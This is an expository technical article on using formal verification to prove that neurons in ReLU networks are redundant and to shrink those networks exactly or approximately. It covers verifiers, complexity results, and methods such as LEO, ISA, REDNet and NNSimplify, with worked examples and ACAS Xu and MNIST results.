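# Formal proofs of redundancy as a route to smaller and more auditable neural networks

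## Networks, verifiers and what counts as a redundant neuron

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small connected units, called neurons. Training adjusts the network's numbers using examples. Engineers choose how many neurons to use before training begins, mostly by rule of thumb, and often end up with more than the task needs. Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, call a neuron redundant if removing it leaves the network's output unchanged. For some neurons, a computer can prove that this holds for every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody tested. The tools come from formal verification, a field of computer science that was first developed to prove things about ordinary programs.

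A smaller network needs less memory and runs faster, which matters on a phone or a drone. It may also be easier to analyze and explain. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) opens by calling small networks "conducive for both automated analysis and explainability". If a small network provably matches a large one, whatever an analyst establishes about the small network's outputs is also true of the large one's, so the analyst can work on the easier network. However, a network that is easier for a program to check may not be easier for a person to understand, so automated analysis and explainability are separate hopes.

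### ReLU networks

In a feedforward network the neurons sit in layers, and numbers flow one way, from the inputs through one or more hidden layers to the outputs. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, then sums the results and a constant called the bias. A hidden neuron then applies an activation function to this sum. Most work on redundancy proofs uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns a sum z into max(0, z), so a positive sum passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes 0. A neuron is active when its sum is positive and inactive when its sum is negative. The ReLUs are the only nonlinear part of the network, so for any fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, the whole network computes one linear formula.

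Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example with two inputs and three hidden neurons, which compute max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂). The output neuron adds the first two values and subtracts the third. Since max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂) equals x₂, the output is x₂ plus any excess of x₁ over x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs. Bollig then keeps the layout but changes the weights to values such as 0.33 and 1.13, which makes the function much harder to interpret. The inputs 3 and 2 give 3.049, 4 and 9 give 9.026, and 4 and 93 give 92.79. The network seems to compute roughly the maximum, but three trials cannot establish how large the error is for other inputs.

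### Putting a question to a verifier

A verifier is a program that can prove whether a network has a given property for every input in a chosen set. The user first defines this set, called the input domain, which might be all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. A verification query combines the domain with a condition on the output, and the verifier checks whether any input in the domain produces an output that meets the condition. It answers SAT if it finds such an input, which it also returns, and UNSAT if it proves that none exists. When the condition describes an unwanted output, UNSAT is the desired answer.

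Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) illustrate their verifier, Reluplex, on a network with one input x and two hidden neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), whose sum is the output. They ask whether the output can lie between 0.5 and 1 when x is in [0, 1]. Reluplex starts with every value at 0, which puts the output outside the required range. It raises the output to 0.5, which no longer agrees with the hidden neurons, so it works backwards, adjusting one value at a time until the whole network is consistent. It stops at x = 0.5, where max(0, x) is 0.5 and max(0, −x) is 0, and returns SAT.

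The same network provides a simple example of a redundancy proof. The query is whether the neuron max(0, −x) can output more than 0 on [0, 1]. That would require a negative x, so the answer is UNSAT and the neuron can be removed. It is a stable neuron, meaning that it never switches between active and inactive on the domain. On the wider domain [−1, 1], the same query is SAT, because x = −1 makes the neuron output 1. Redundancy is therefore always relative to a domain. Katz and colleagues describe this network's output as always identical to its input, which is true on [0, 1] but not in general, because the network computes |x| over all numbers.

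### Soundness, completeness and running out of time

A verifier is sound if its answers are true, and complete if it can in principle settle every query. Katz and colleagues prove that Reluplex's rules are sound and complete, but their software uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. It monitors the accumulated rounding error, though they concede that this monitoring "does not guarantee soundness".

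Many faster verifiers give up completeness. They replace each undecided ReLU with a simpler shape that encloses its graph, then use these shapes to calculate an output range that contains the true one but may be wider. If this range excludes all forbidden outputs, the property is proved. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to split the input domain, or treat an undecided neuron's two states as separate cases, and try again.

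Even a complete verifier may not finish in a reasonable time. In *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues (2019) ran 1,069 queries, each checking whether an apparently inactive neuron could ever become non-zero, with a limit of four hours per query. Of these, 535 returned UNSAT, 15 returned SAT and 519 timed out. A timeout leaves the neuron in place, so the number of neurons this method removes is a lower limit on the number that are redundant.

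Verification is slow because a network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive neurons. Checking one pattern is easy, since the network is then linear, but 300 neurons allow about 10⁹⁰ patterns. Katz and colleagues argued that the basic query is NP-complete, which means that a method that is fast in all cases would also give fast solutions to many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their argument encodes logical formulas as networks. For inputs that are 0 or 1, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) equals 1 exactly when at least one input is 1, so a single ReLU computes "or". Enough of these pieces can encode any formula in 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, so a fast verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

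Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, pointed out two gaps in the original proof. It never bounded the length of the numbers in a satisfying input, and its method for making real-valued inputs behave like 0s and 1s did not quite work. They repaired both gaps, so the result stands, and showed that the problem is hard even with one hidden layer and a single output. They also found that the query takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, which is one reason to expect that removing ReLUs helps a verifier.

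Typical cases are also easier than the worst case. Katz and colleagues often found that fixing the states of about a tenth of the neurons determined the states of all the others.

### Pruning by rule of thumb and pruning by proof

Most people who shrink networks do so without a verifier. They delete the connections with the smallest weights, which they assume matter least, and drop any neuron that has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing connections. They then retrain the remaining network and measure its accuracy on test data. Lahav and Katz grant that such heuristic pruning has been very successful at reducing size. But it gives no assurance about inputs outside the test set, where the pruned network may behave quite differently from the original.

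Small weights are also an imperfect guide to redundancy. Gokulanathan and colleagues give an example of a small network whose weights all have the same magnitude, so a rule based on size can't distinguish between them. One neuron computes the difference between two others that always have the same value, so a verifier can prove that the neuron's output is always 0. Deleting such a neuron doesn't change the network's output, so no retraining is needed to recover accuracy.

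The verifier that Gokulanathan and colleagues used could not express "not equal to 0", so they checked whether a neuron's output could reach 0.01. UNSAT therefore proves only that the output stays below 0.01, which is slightly weaker than the complete equivalence they claim. They removed almost the same neurons when they tried other thresholds, so the outputs of these neurons are probably always 0, but the queries did not prove that.

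A redundancy proof also certifies only that two networks agree on its domain, not that either is correct. The reduced network therefore keeps any errors the original makes there.

### What "the same" can mean

Researchers use several guarantees that differ in important ways. In the table, f is the original network and g is the smaller one.

| Guarantee | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Exact equivalence | f(x) = g(x) for every x in the domain |
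| ε-equivalence | no output of g differs from the matching output of f by more than ε, for every x in the domain |
| Same predicted label | f and g choose the same class for every x in the domain |
| One-sided bound | g(x) is never below f(x) on the domain (or never above it) |
| Equivalence for most inputs | one of these guarantees, with a stated part of the domain exempt |

Exact equivalence implies all the other notions of redundancy. The small network |x| shows how the others differ. Deleting its second hidden neuron leaves max(0, x), which equals |x| on [0, 1]. On [−0.1, 1] the two functions differ by at most 0.1, so they are ε-equivalent for ε = 0.1. On any domain, max(0, x) is at most |x|. This one-sided bound holds even though the gap grows without limit as x goes to −∞.

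*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) recommends ε-equivalence for networks that predict quantities and the same-label guarantee for classifiers. Neither implies the other. Multiplying every output by ten changes no label but changes the outputs a lot. ε-equivalence lets each score shift by up to ε, so the leading class can lose ε while the runner-up gains ε, and the label is guaranteed to stay the same only where the original network's lead exceeds 2ε.

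A one-sided bound is enough for some purposes. If the smaller network g is never below the original network f, and g never exceeds 10, then f never exceeds 10. But if g reaches 11, f may or may not exceed 10. Abstract networks are smaller networks that bound the original in this way without equalling it. Adding ε to the outputs of an ε-equivalent network also gives an upper bound, but a one-sided bound alone doesn't limit how far apart the two networks can be.

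Some guarantees exempt certain inputs to avoid failing over trivial cases. Lahav and Katz suggest ignoring borderline inputs, where the original network's top two scores were nearly equal. Teuber and colleagues base the exemption on the network's confidence in its classification, which lets them verify equivalence over large parts of the input space. Their guarantee therefore depends on the confidence scores, and a badly calibrated network can be confident and wrong.

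If each neuron removal leaves a network exactly equivalent to the previous one, the final network is exactly equivalent to the original. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) warns that approximate equivalence may not carry over in this way. With ε-equivalence the errors can add up, so two steps of ε each guarantee only 2ε overall.

### The two-copy query

A verifier can compare two networks, f and g, by treating them as a single network that feeds the same input to both. For ε-equivalence, the query is whether some output can differ by more than ε, and for labels, it is whether the two can assign different classes. An UNSAT result proves the guarantee, and a SAT result comes with an input on which it fails. For |x| and max(0, x), the combined network can compute the difference directly, which is max(0, −x), and the query is whether this can be nonzero. When the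 two networks differ in a single neuron, Lahav and Katz duplicate only the part from that neuron onwards, since everything before it is identical.

Using two full copies doubles the number of ReLUs. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) show that exact equivalence over all real inputs can be decided in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer, but is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers from two upwards. coNP-completeness is the counterpart of NP-completeness for problems where "no" answers, here failures of equivalence, have short, checkable evidence. Teuber and colleagues prove that the same-label guarantee is also coNP-complete on a bounded or otherwise restricted domain, and earlier work had proved the same for ε-equivalence.

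Finding the smallest network is also hard. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves this for two hidden layers and uses the result to justify approximate and restricted methods. The practical aim is a network that is smaller but not guaranteed to be the smallest.

### ACAS Xu, the usual test case

Much of the evidence comes from neural networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which was worryingly large for certified aircraft hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of these networks, and later researchers have continued to use them.

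Each network has 5 inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The 5 outputs are scores for the possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The predicted label is the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 hidden ReLU neurons in 6 layers of 50. The developers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

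The networks suit verifiers well because they have few inputs and an engineer can write down what they should do. Katz and colleagues proved for 42 of them that the advisory is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. They also found an input on which one network's output differed from the lookup table's. But the networks are very small, and five inputs is unusually few. Even a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784.

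## Proving that a neuron never switches, and folding it away

A ReLU neuron that never switches between active and inactive over its input domain adds no nonlinearity to the network there. If it is stably inactive, it outputs 0 for every input in the domain, so deleting it doesn't change the network's output there. If it is stably active, it passes its sum on unchanged, so it computes a linear formula that other neurons can take over.

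Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, four hidden neurons, and the output y = 2h₁ + 5h₂ − h₃ + h₄.

| Neuron | Range of its sum for x in [0, 1] | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ = max(0, x + 1) | 1 to 2 | stably active |
| h₂ = max(0, −x − 0.5) | −1.5 to −0.5 | stably inactive |
| h₃ = max(0, x − 0.5) | −0.5 to 0.5 | switches at x = 0.5 |
| h₄ = max(0, 2x + 3) | 3 to 5 | stably active |

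Since h₂ is always 0, its term drops out of y. The two stably active neurons are h₁ = x + 1 and h₄ = 2x + 3. Because 2x + 3 = 2(x + 1) + 1, we can replace h₄ with 2h₁ + 1, which gives y = 4h₁ + 1 − h₃. The network now has two hidden neurons instead of four and produces the same output for every x from 0 to 1.

At x = −2, outside the domain, h₂ is 1.5 and the other neurons are 0, so the original network gives 7.5, while the reduced network gives 1. The two networks agree for every x from −0.5 upwards, but a proof for [0, 1] doesn't show where the agreement ends.

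### Folding stably active neurons

Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, give the general rule behind the removal of h₄. It forms part of LEO, their algorithm for shrinking a network without changing its function on a domain. Suppose the incoming weights of a stably active neuron i are a linear combination of the weights of other stably active neurons k in the same layer, with coefficients αₖ. Then

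hᵢ = Σ αₖhₖ + (bᵢ − Σ αₖbₖ),

where the b's are biases. Any neuron in the next layer that gave hᵢ the weight v can instead add αₖv to its weight on each hₖ, and v times the bracket to its own bias. In the example α is 2 and the bracket is 3 − 2 × 1 = 1. Anyone implementing LEO should follow the proof in the paper and not the pseudocode, which has a plus sign inside the bracket. That would turn the 1 into a 5.

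A layer that receives m numbers never needs more than m stably active neurons, since any m + 1 lists of m weights are linearly dependent. This helps when a wide layer follows a narrow one, but rarely in the first layer of an image classifier, where each neuron has hundreds of incoming weights.

If all the neurons in a layer are stable, the layer computes a linear function, and LEO merges it into the next layer by multiplying the two sets of weights. If they are all stably inactive, the layer always outputs zero, so the network's output is constant on the domain. Serra and colleagues don't expect either case in practice except on very small domains.

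When the weights are linearly independent, a stably active neuron can still be removed if something else carries its contribution. *Linearity-based neural network compression* (Dobler and Lemmerich, 2025) uses shortcut connections that skip the layer. In the example, a shortcut would connect x directly to the output and give y = 4x + 5 − h₃. Removing one neuron between layers of widths a and c deletes a + c + 1 parameters, but the shortcuts add a × c. Several removed neurons can share the same shortcuts, so the network shrinks once more than ac/(a + c + 1) neurons are removed from a layer. Between two layers of 100 neurons, that means at least 50.

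*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) presents REDNet, which removes stably active neurons without adding shortcut connections. REDNet replaces all the stably active neurons in a layer with one new neuron for each neuron in the next layer. Each new neuron computes the replaced neurons' combined contribution to its counterpart in the next layer. In the paper's example, two inputs range over [−1, 1], and three stably active neurons together contribute x₁ − x₂ + 1 to one output and 3x₁ + x₂ + 7 to the other, so two new neurons can replace them. The second formula never falls below 3, so a ReLU passes it unchanged. The first can fall to −1, so REDNet raises its bias by 1 and subtracts 1 again at the output. This method reduces the number of neurons only if the next layer is smaller than the group being replaced, so REDNet works backwards from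 the output layer, which is usually small.

REDNet cut the number of ReLU neurons by a factor of 10.6 on average and 95 in the best case. It prepares a network for a particular verification problem, so its domain is that problem's input region. For a robustness check, this region might contain only slightly altered copies of one image. A neuron that switches somewhere on the set of all images may well be stable on such a small region. The reduced network is therefore a temporary aid to one proof and can't replace the original in general use.

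REDNet needs a bound on each combined formula to choose the bias. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gives a construction that needs no bound if the layer's inputs are never negative, which is always true when they come from an earlier ReLU layer. Suppose two outputs need 3g₁ − 2g₂ and −g₁ + 4g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are inputs. Adding g₁ + 2g₂ to both gives 4g₁ and 6g₂, which are never negative. Three ReLU neurons can compute 4g₁, 6g₂ and g₁ + 2g₂, and subtracting the third value from the other two recovers the original formulas. In general, K outputs need K + 1 neurons, however many stably active neurons there were before. A classifier that only has to pick the top class can omit the shared neuron, since adding the same number to every score doesn't change the ranking. The equality is exact in real arithmetic, but in the program's single-precision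 arithmetic the scores differed by about 0.00003.

### The min/max test

For a neuron in the first hidden layer, finding the range of the sum is easy. In later layers the sum depends on earlier ReLUs, each of which may be on or off. LEO handles this with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which maximises or minimises a linear formula under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. For each neuron it introduces the sum s, the output h, an auxiliary quantity h′ = max(0, −s), and a variable z that is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive:

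- s = w·x + b = h − h′
- 0 ≤ h ≤ Mz
- 0 ≤ h′ ≤ M′(1 − z)
- z is 0 or 1

Here x stands for the values entering the neuron, and M and M′ are constant upper bounds on h and h′. If z = 1, the third line forces h′ to 0, so h equals s, and s can't be negative. If z = 0, the second line forces h to 0, so s equals −h′ and can't be positive. The constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly.

To test a neuron, the solver maximises and minimises the neuron's sum over the whole domain, subject to these constraints for every neuron in the earlier layers. A maximum of 0 or less proves the neuron stably inactive, and a minimum of 0 or more proves it stably active. The solver can usually stop early. An upper bound below 0 proves the neuron stably inactive even if the exact maximum is unknown, and a single input with a positive sum proves that it is not.

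Interval arithmetic takes less computation than the MILP test. It carries a range for each neuron forward through the network but ignores that neurons depend on the same input. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, note that this makes its bounds loose. Suppose a second-layer neuron in the example computes max(0, 2h₁ − h₄). Its sum is always −1, because h₄ = 2h₁ + 1, and the MILP test finds this exact value. Interval arithmetic uses only the separate ranges, 1 to 2 for h₁ and 3 to 5 for h₄, so it puts the sum between −3 and 1 and can't rule out that the neuron switches.

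Loose bounds are still sound, so any neuron they show to be stable really is stable. REDNet computes such bounds quickly with a method called CROWN and keeps any neuron that CROWN can't prove stable. Zhong and colleagues prove that deciding stability is NP-hard, so some compromise between speed and completeness is unavoidable.

The test that takes the least computation uses only the signs of a neuron's weights and bias. A neuron in the second hidden layer or later must be stably active if it has no negative weights and no negative bias, because all its inputs are at least 0. Dobler and Lemmerich looked for such neurons in 61 networks, each trained on a different classification task. They found 18 neurons with only positive weights and biases, but all 18 were in the first hidden layer, where inputs may be negative. The sign test therefore did not prove any neuron stably active in the 61 networks.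 This is weak evidence about how many neurons were actually stable, because a neuron with weights of both signs can be stable too.

### NNSimplify: simulate first, then verify

A single input that activates a neuron proves that it isn't stably inactive, and such inputs are easy to find. NNSimplify, a tool built by Gokulanathan and colleagues, therefore looks for them before calling a verifier. It runs 20,000 random inputs through each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and rules out every hidden neuron that outputs a nonzero value for any of them. This left 1,069 of the 13,500 neurons as candidates, just under 8%.

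NNSimplify then sends a separate query for each candidate to Marabou, an existing verifier. Each query includes the network only up to the candidate's layer, because later layers can't affect the candidate's value, so queries about early neurons involve only a small part of the network. The queries are independent and can run on separate machines. Once they finish, NNSimplify deletes every neuron with a proof, along with its connections.

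The 535 UNSAT answers allowed the tool to remove 4% of the neurons, while almost half of the queries timed out. Most networks lost between 11 and 15 of their 300 neurons, and one lost 29. Better verifiers could raise the total to at most 7.8%, even if every candidate that timed out were always 0, because the simulations had already ruled out all the other neurons. NNSimplify could remove more by also looking for neurons that always share the same value or that are linear combinations of others, which Gokulanathan and colleagues leave to future work.

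Because the queries used a threshold of 0.01, the proofs allow a deleted neuron to have an output slightly above 0, which could matter if its outgoing weight is large. With a weight of 50, an output of 0.009 would shift a sum in the next layer by 0.45. The min/max test avoids this problem by bounding the sum before the ReLU, since the output is exactly 0 if that sum can't exceed 0.

### From one neuron at a time to all at once

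LEO applies the min/max test to each neuron in turn, from the first layer to the last. Serra and colleagues tried it on classifiers for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The domain was all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The networks had two hidden layers of 25, 50 or 100 neurons. Processing one network of the largest size took roughly seven minutes.

Many of these optimisation problems are nearly identical: they share the same constraints and differ only in which sum they maximise or minimise. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) replaces them with a single search called ISA, for "Identifying Stable Activations". ISA relies on the fact that two inputs are enough to disprove a neuron's stability, one that activates it and one that doesn't, whereas proving stability requires accounting for every input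 in the domain. One well-chosen input can also help disprove stability for many neurons at once.

ISA first runs the training data through the network and lists the neurons that were always active or always inactive. It then encodes the entire network as one MILP and searches for an input that switches as many of the listed neurons as possible into the state not yet seen. Neurons that switch are removed from the list, and the search repeats until the solver proves that no input in the domain can switch any of the remaining neurons, which are therefore stable.

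Suppose the training data for the four-neuron network consists of the single input x = 0.2. At that input, h₁ and h₄ are active, and h₂ and h₃ are inactive. The solver might next try x = 0.9, which activates h₃ and so rules it out as a neuron that never switches. No x between 0 and 1 changes the state of h₁, h₂ or h₄, so one final proof covers all three.

ISA also gets useful inputs from the solver's intermediate steps. During its search, a MILP solver repeatedly solves an easier version of the problem in which z can be a fraction, such as 0.4. A real neuron is either active or inactive, so the neuron values in that solution may be wrong. But the network input is still valid, so ISA runs it through the real network and checks which neurons it switches.

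For a network with N hidden neurons, ISA needs to solve the problem at most N + 1 times, because every round except the last crosses off at least one neuron. In practice, it updates its lists while the solver is running and needs only one call. A companion algorithm, LEO++, then deletes and merges neurons for a whole layer in one step. The guarantee depends on the solver being correct, because the proof is the solver's final result that no further input exists.

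ISA's median speedup over LEO's neuron-by-neuron method was 83 times on MNIST, 183 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 137 times on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The speedup grew with network size. On MNIST networks with two hidden layers, the median rose from 77 times at width 100 to 193 times at width 400. This allowed Serra and colleagues to compress networks with five hidden layers of 100 neurons or two hidden layers of 800. But ISA still solves an NP-hard problem, and some runs on the deeper networks reached the three-hour limit.

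### Why the training method matters

How many stable neurons there are to find depends heavily on how the network was trained. ℓ1 regularisation is a common training option that adds a penalty proportional to the total absolute size of the weights, which pushes them towards 0. Here are the average results from LEO for 31 MNIST networks per row, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

| Strength of ℓ1 penalty | Test accuracy | Stable neurons | Neurons removed |
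|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.00% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 98.14% | 29.4% | 14.9% |
| 0.0005 | 97.14% | 77.5% | 30.8% |

Without the penalty, LEO could not remove anything at any of the three widths. A mild penalty improved accuracy slightly and made about 15% of the neurons removable. A stronger one doubled that share but lowered accuracy by nearly a percentage point.

Serra and colleagues found that ℓ1 regularisation makes a neuron's weights orders of magnitude smaller than its bias. Pixel values never exceed 1, so if the absolute values of the weights add up to less than the absolute value of the bias, the sign of the bias decides whether the neuron is on or off for every image.

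LEO's figures understate how much exact compression these networks allow, because LEO removed only stably inactive neurons. It also found many stably active neurons, but their weights were linearly independent, so its merging rule never applied. REDNet's construction doesn't need linear dependence. In the networks with the strongest penalty, the second hidden layer had about 58 stably active neurons on average and fed only 10 outputs, so 10 rebuilt neurons could replace them.

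The larger 2021 experiments showed the same pattern. Without an ℓ1 penalty, exact compression was negligible. On MNIST, sufficiently large ℓ1-regularised networks that matched the accuracy of unregularised ones could lose around 20% of their neurons and 40% of their connections. The share of connections is higher because a connection disappears when the neuron at either end is deleted.

For CIFAR-10, the paper's abstract gives a higher figure, up to 56% of connections, with a penalty that "does not worsen accuracy". In the detailed results, however, the networks that lost 56% averaged 53.6% accuracy, against 54.3% without regularisation. The largest reduction with no drop in average accuracy was 32%. These networks are also weak classifiers by modern standards. They get nearly half their images wrong, so they may not be a good guide to how far a network that performs well can be compressed.

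An unregularised image classifier can have no stable neurons even if some of its neurons do nothing useful on real images. The domain contains every possible combination of pixel values, most of which look like random noise, and a neuron that switches only on noise still counts as unstable. Serra and colleagues excluded some of these inputs by requiring the pixel values of an MNIST image to add up to between 15 and 320, the range seen in the data, instead of between 0 and 784. On the networks for which the search finished within the time limit, it became about 18% faster on average. Narrowing the domain never reduces the number of stable neurons and may increase it, but the guarantee then covers fewer inputs.

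### Connections that magnitude pruning would keep

Serra and colleagues also compared exact compression with magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights first. They ranked the connections removed with the stably inactive neurons by size among all the connections in the network. Some were in the 99th percentile, so magnitude pruning would delete them only after removing almost everything else. When both methods deleted the same number of connections, magnitude pruning missed on average 18% of those exact compression removed.

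This is to be expected, because a neuron with a large negative bias can have large weights and still never activate, and its outgoing weights can be any size because they only ever multiply 0. The comparison doesn't show that exact compression produces smaller networks, though, since magnitude pruning can continue long after the exact method has removed everything it can.

### When samples replace the proof

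The final proof is the slow part of ISA. Serra and colleagues tested a shortcut that skips it and treats every neuron that never switched on the training data as stable. On average, the shortcut marked 32% of neurons as stable on MNIST, 41% on CIFAR-10 and 42% on CIFAR-100. When they counted how many of these neurons switched on the test images, the error was 1.16%, 0.60% and 1.19% respectively.

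Those error rates are low, but they come from test images that resemble the training images, so they don't measure how often a neuron would switch somewhere in the full domain. NNSimplify offers a rough comparison because it used a verifier, Marabou, to search for exceptions. Marabou settled 550 candidates and found that 15 of them (2.7%) activate on some input that 20,000 random samples had missed. The rate among the 519 candidates that timed out is unknown.

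*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* gives −v × max(0, −s) as the error from treating a neuron as always active when it isn't, where s is the neuron's sum and v is its outgoing weight. The error is 0 while s stays positive, and its size grows in proportion to how far s falls below 0. This suggests an option between guessing that the neuron is always active and requiring a proof that it never switches. If a solver proves that s never falls below −0.1, treating the neuron as always active changes the next layer's sum by at most 0.1 times the absolute value of v.

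Dobler and Lemmerich found no provably linear neurons, so they guess from sample inputs. They measure how often each neuron is active and replace the most active ones with shortcuts, lowering the required activation rate until the network is as small as they want. In most of the 61 models, accuracy was unaffected even at a quarter of the original size, but a few lost up to 50 percentage points. Dobler and Lemmerich call compression "lossless" when measured accuracy doesn't fall. The title of the LEO paper uses the same word for networks that give identical outputs on the whole domain. Serra and colleagues noticed this ambiguity and switched to "exact compression" in 2021.

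Plate and colleagues combine proof and sampling in a single procedure, which they designed for optimisation. Engineers sometimes train a network to imitate a slow simulation, for example of a chemical reactor, and then use a MILP solver to search for the operating conditions that give the best result. Each unstable neuron adds a yes-or-no variable to that search. Their method reduces the number of linear regions, which are the parts of the input domain on which the network computes a single linear formula. It has four steps:

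1. Compute bounds on every neuron's sum and delete the neurons whose upper bound is below 0.
2. Find neurons that are active on at most 10% of sampled inputs, lower their biases until they are inactive on the whole sample, and delete them.
3. Merge pairs of neurons whose outputs on the sample are nearly proportional.
4. Find neurons that are active on at least 90% of the sample, raise their biases, and treat them as always active.

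Only the first step keeps the guarantee. The bounds hold for every input in the domain, so the deleted neurons are stably inactive. The other three steps change the function the network computes, and the size of that change is estimated from a sample.

A neuron that computes max(0, x − 0.95) on [0, 1] shows what the second step does. It is active for only one input in twenty, so the method lowers its bias to about −1 and deletes it. To compensate for the neuron's average output of 0.00125, the method adds 0.00125 times the outgoing weight to the next layer's bias. This brings the average error close to 0 but doesn't limit the worst case. At x = 1, the neuron used to output 0.05, so an error of nearly 0.05 times the outgoing weight remains.

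The fourth step carries a different risk. In the MILP encoding, treating a neuron as always active means fixing z at 1, which forces its sum to be at least 0. If some input outside the sample would make the sum negative, this constraint excludes that input from the search. The solver might then miss the best operating conditions without any sign of the error.

In return, the searches become much faster. On an eight-layer gasification model trained without regularisation, the solver did not finish within two hours for any of the five original networks, but it finished for all five reduced networks in under three minutes on average, including reduction time. In a larger problem, designing a production route for sustainable aviation fuel, reducing ℓ1-regularised networks cut solving time by 40% to 50%, and the best designs found with the reduced networks typically cost within 1% of the reference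 solution.

Losing a guarantee matters less in optimisation than in verification. Optimisation produces one set of operating conditions, and an engineer can run the original network on it to see whether the prediction holds. A verification claim covers every input in a domain, so it cannot be checked as easily.

Even so, in two cases the fuel problem had no solution once it contained the reduced networks. Plate and colleagues think the most likely cause is small errors in a network that predicts how much of each hydrocarbon a reactor produces. The shares must add up to 1, so the model calculates the last share by subtracting the others from 1. If the reduced network slightly overestimates the others and their sum exceeds 1, the last share is negative, and the solver rejects the design as impossible.

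## Removing neurons that do switch

Most neurons in a trained network switch somewhere on the input domain. On the ACAS Xu networks, NNSimplify removed the 4% of neurons it could prove stably inactive, and including stably active ones gained Lahav and Katz only another 0.2%. Lahav and Katz therefore also look for neurons whose switching doesn't affect the output, or affects it only by an amount they can bound.

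Lahav and Katz describe removal as two steps in *Network Simplification*, the slides that accompany their paper. They first replace the neuron's ReLU with a linear function, such as 0 or the unchanged sum, and then merge consecutive linear parts of the network. A neuron replaced by 0 can be deleted immediately. Any other replacement leaves a linear formula that other neurons or connections have to compute, as with a stably active neuron.

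### Changes that cancel out

Suppose a first-layer neuron computes h = max(0, x) for an input x between −1 and 1, so it switches at 0. The next layer computes g₁ = max(0, h + 1) and g₂ = max(0, h + 2), and the output is g₂ − g₁. At x = 1, replacing h with 0 lowers g₁ from 2 to 1 and g₂ from 3 to 2, so the output is still 1. The output is also 1 for every other x, with or without the replacement.

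Lahav and Katz call a neuron k-forward-redundant if a linear function can replace its ReLU without changing any value k layers later. In the example, h is redundant for k = 2 but not for k = 1. If no value changes in one layer, none can change in later layers, so a proof for any k establishes exact equivalence.

To prove that a neuron's ReLU is redundant, Lahav and Katz duplicate only the part of the network from that neuron onwards. One copy keeps the ReLU and the other uses the linear replacement. A verifier then checks whether any input in the domain gives some neuron k layers later different values in the two copies, and an UNSAT result proves the redundancy. A small k keeps the query small because later layers can be left out, but it misses redundant neurons whose replacement causes changes that cancel out in those layers. For networks that predict quantities, Lahav and Katz compare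 the copies at the output layer.

### Keeping only the label

For classifiers, they use a weaker condition. A neuron is result-preserving redundant if the network without it still assigns the same label to every input in the domain. In their example, a network with one input between −1 and 1 chooses class 1 above 0.1 and class 2 below. One of its neurons is active only above 0.2, where it raises the score of class 1 and lowers that of class 2. At 0.5, the scores are 1.3 for class 1 and 0.3 for class 2. Replacing the neuron with 0 changes them to 1.0 and 0.6, so class 1 still wins by a smaller margin.

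The query again uses two copies of the network from the neuron onwards, one with the neuron removed. Both copies run to the output, and the query checks whether they give any input different labels. Stable and forward-redundant neurons always pass this test, as do neurons that only strengthen a decision the rest of the network already makes. Removing a neuron of this last kind changes the scores, however, so a system that uses them, for example to refer uncertain cases to a person, may behave differently.

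Both tests take more work than a stability test, which needs only the layers before the neuron. They also need two copies of later layers.

### Replacing a ReLU with a straight line

If neither test succeeds, a straight line may still come close to the ReLU. Suppose the neuron's sum s always lies between a negative lower bound lb and a positive upper bound ub. The line with the smallest maximum error is

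(ub / (ub − lb)) × s + (−lb × ub) / (2(ub − lb)).

Its maximum error equals its intercept, the second term. For lb = −1 and ub = 3, the slope is 0.75 and the error is 0.375:

| Sum | ReLU | Line | Error of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.375 | 0.375 too low |
| 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 too high |
| 3 | 3 | 2.625 | 0.375 too low |

Any other line would have a larger error at one of these three points. Treating the neuron as always inactive would give an error of up to 3, and treating it as always active would give an error of up to 1.

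Lahav and Katz call the neuron relaxed-redundant if the line's error is below a threshold that the user chooses. This test needs no verifier once the bounds are known. When one of −lb and ub is much smaller than the other, the error is slightly less than half the smaller value, so only nearly stable neurons meet a tight threshold. With ub = 3, keeping the error below 0.01 requires lb to be above about −0.02.

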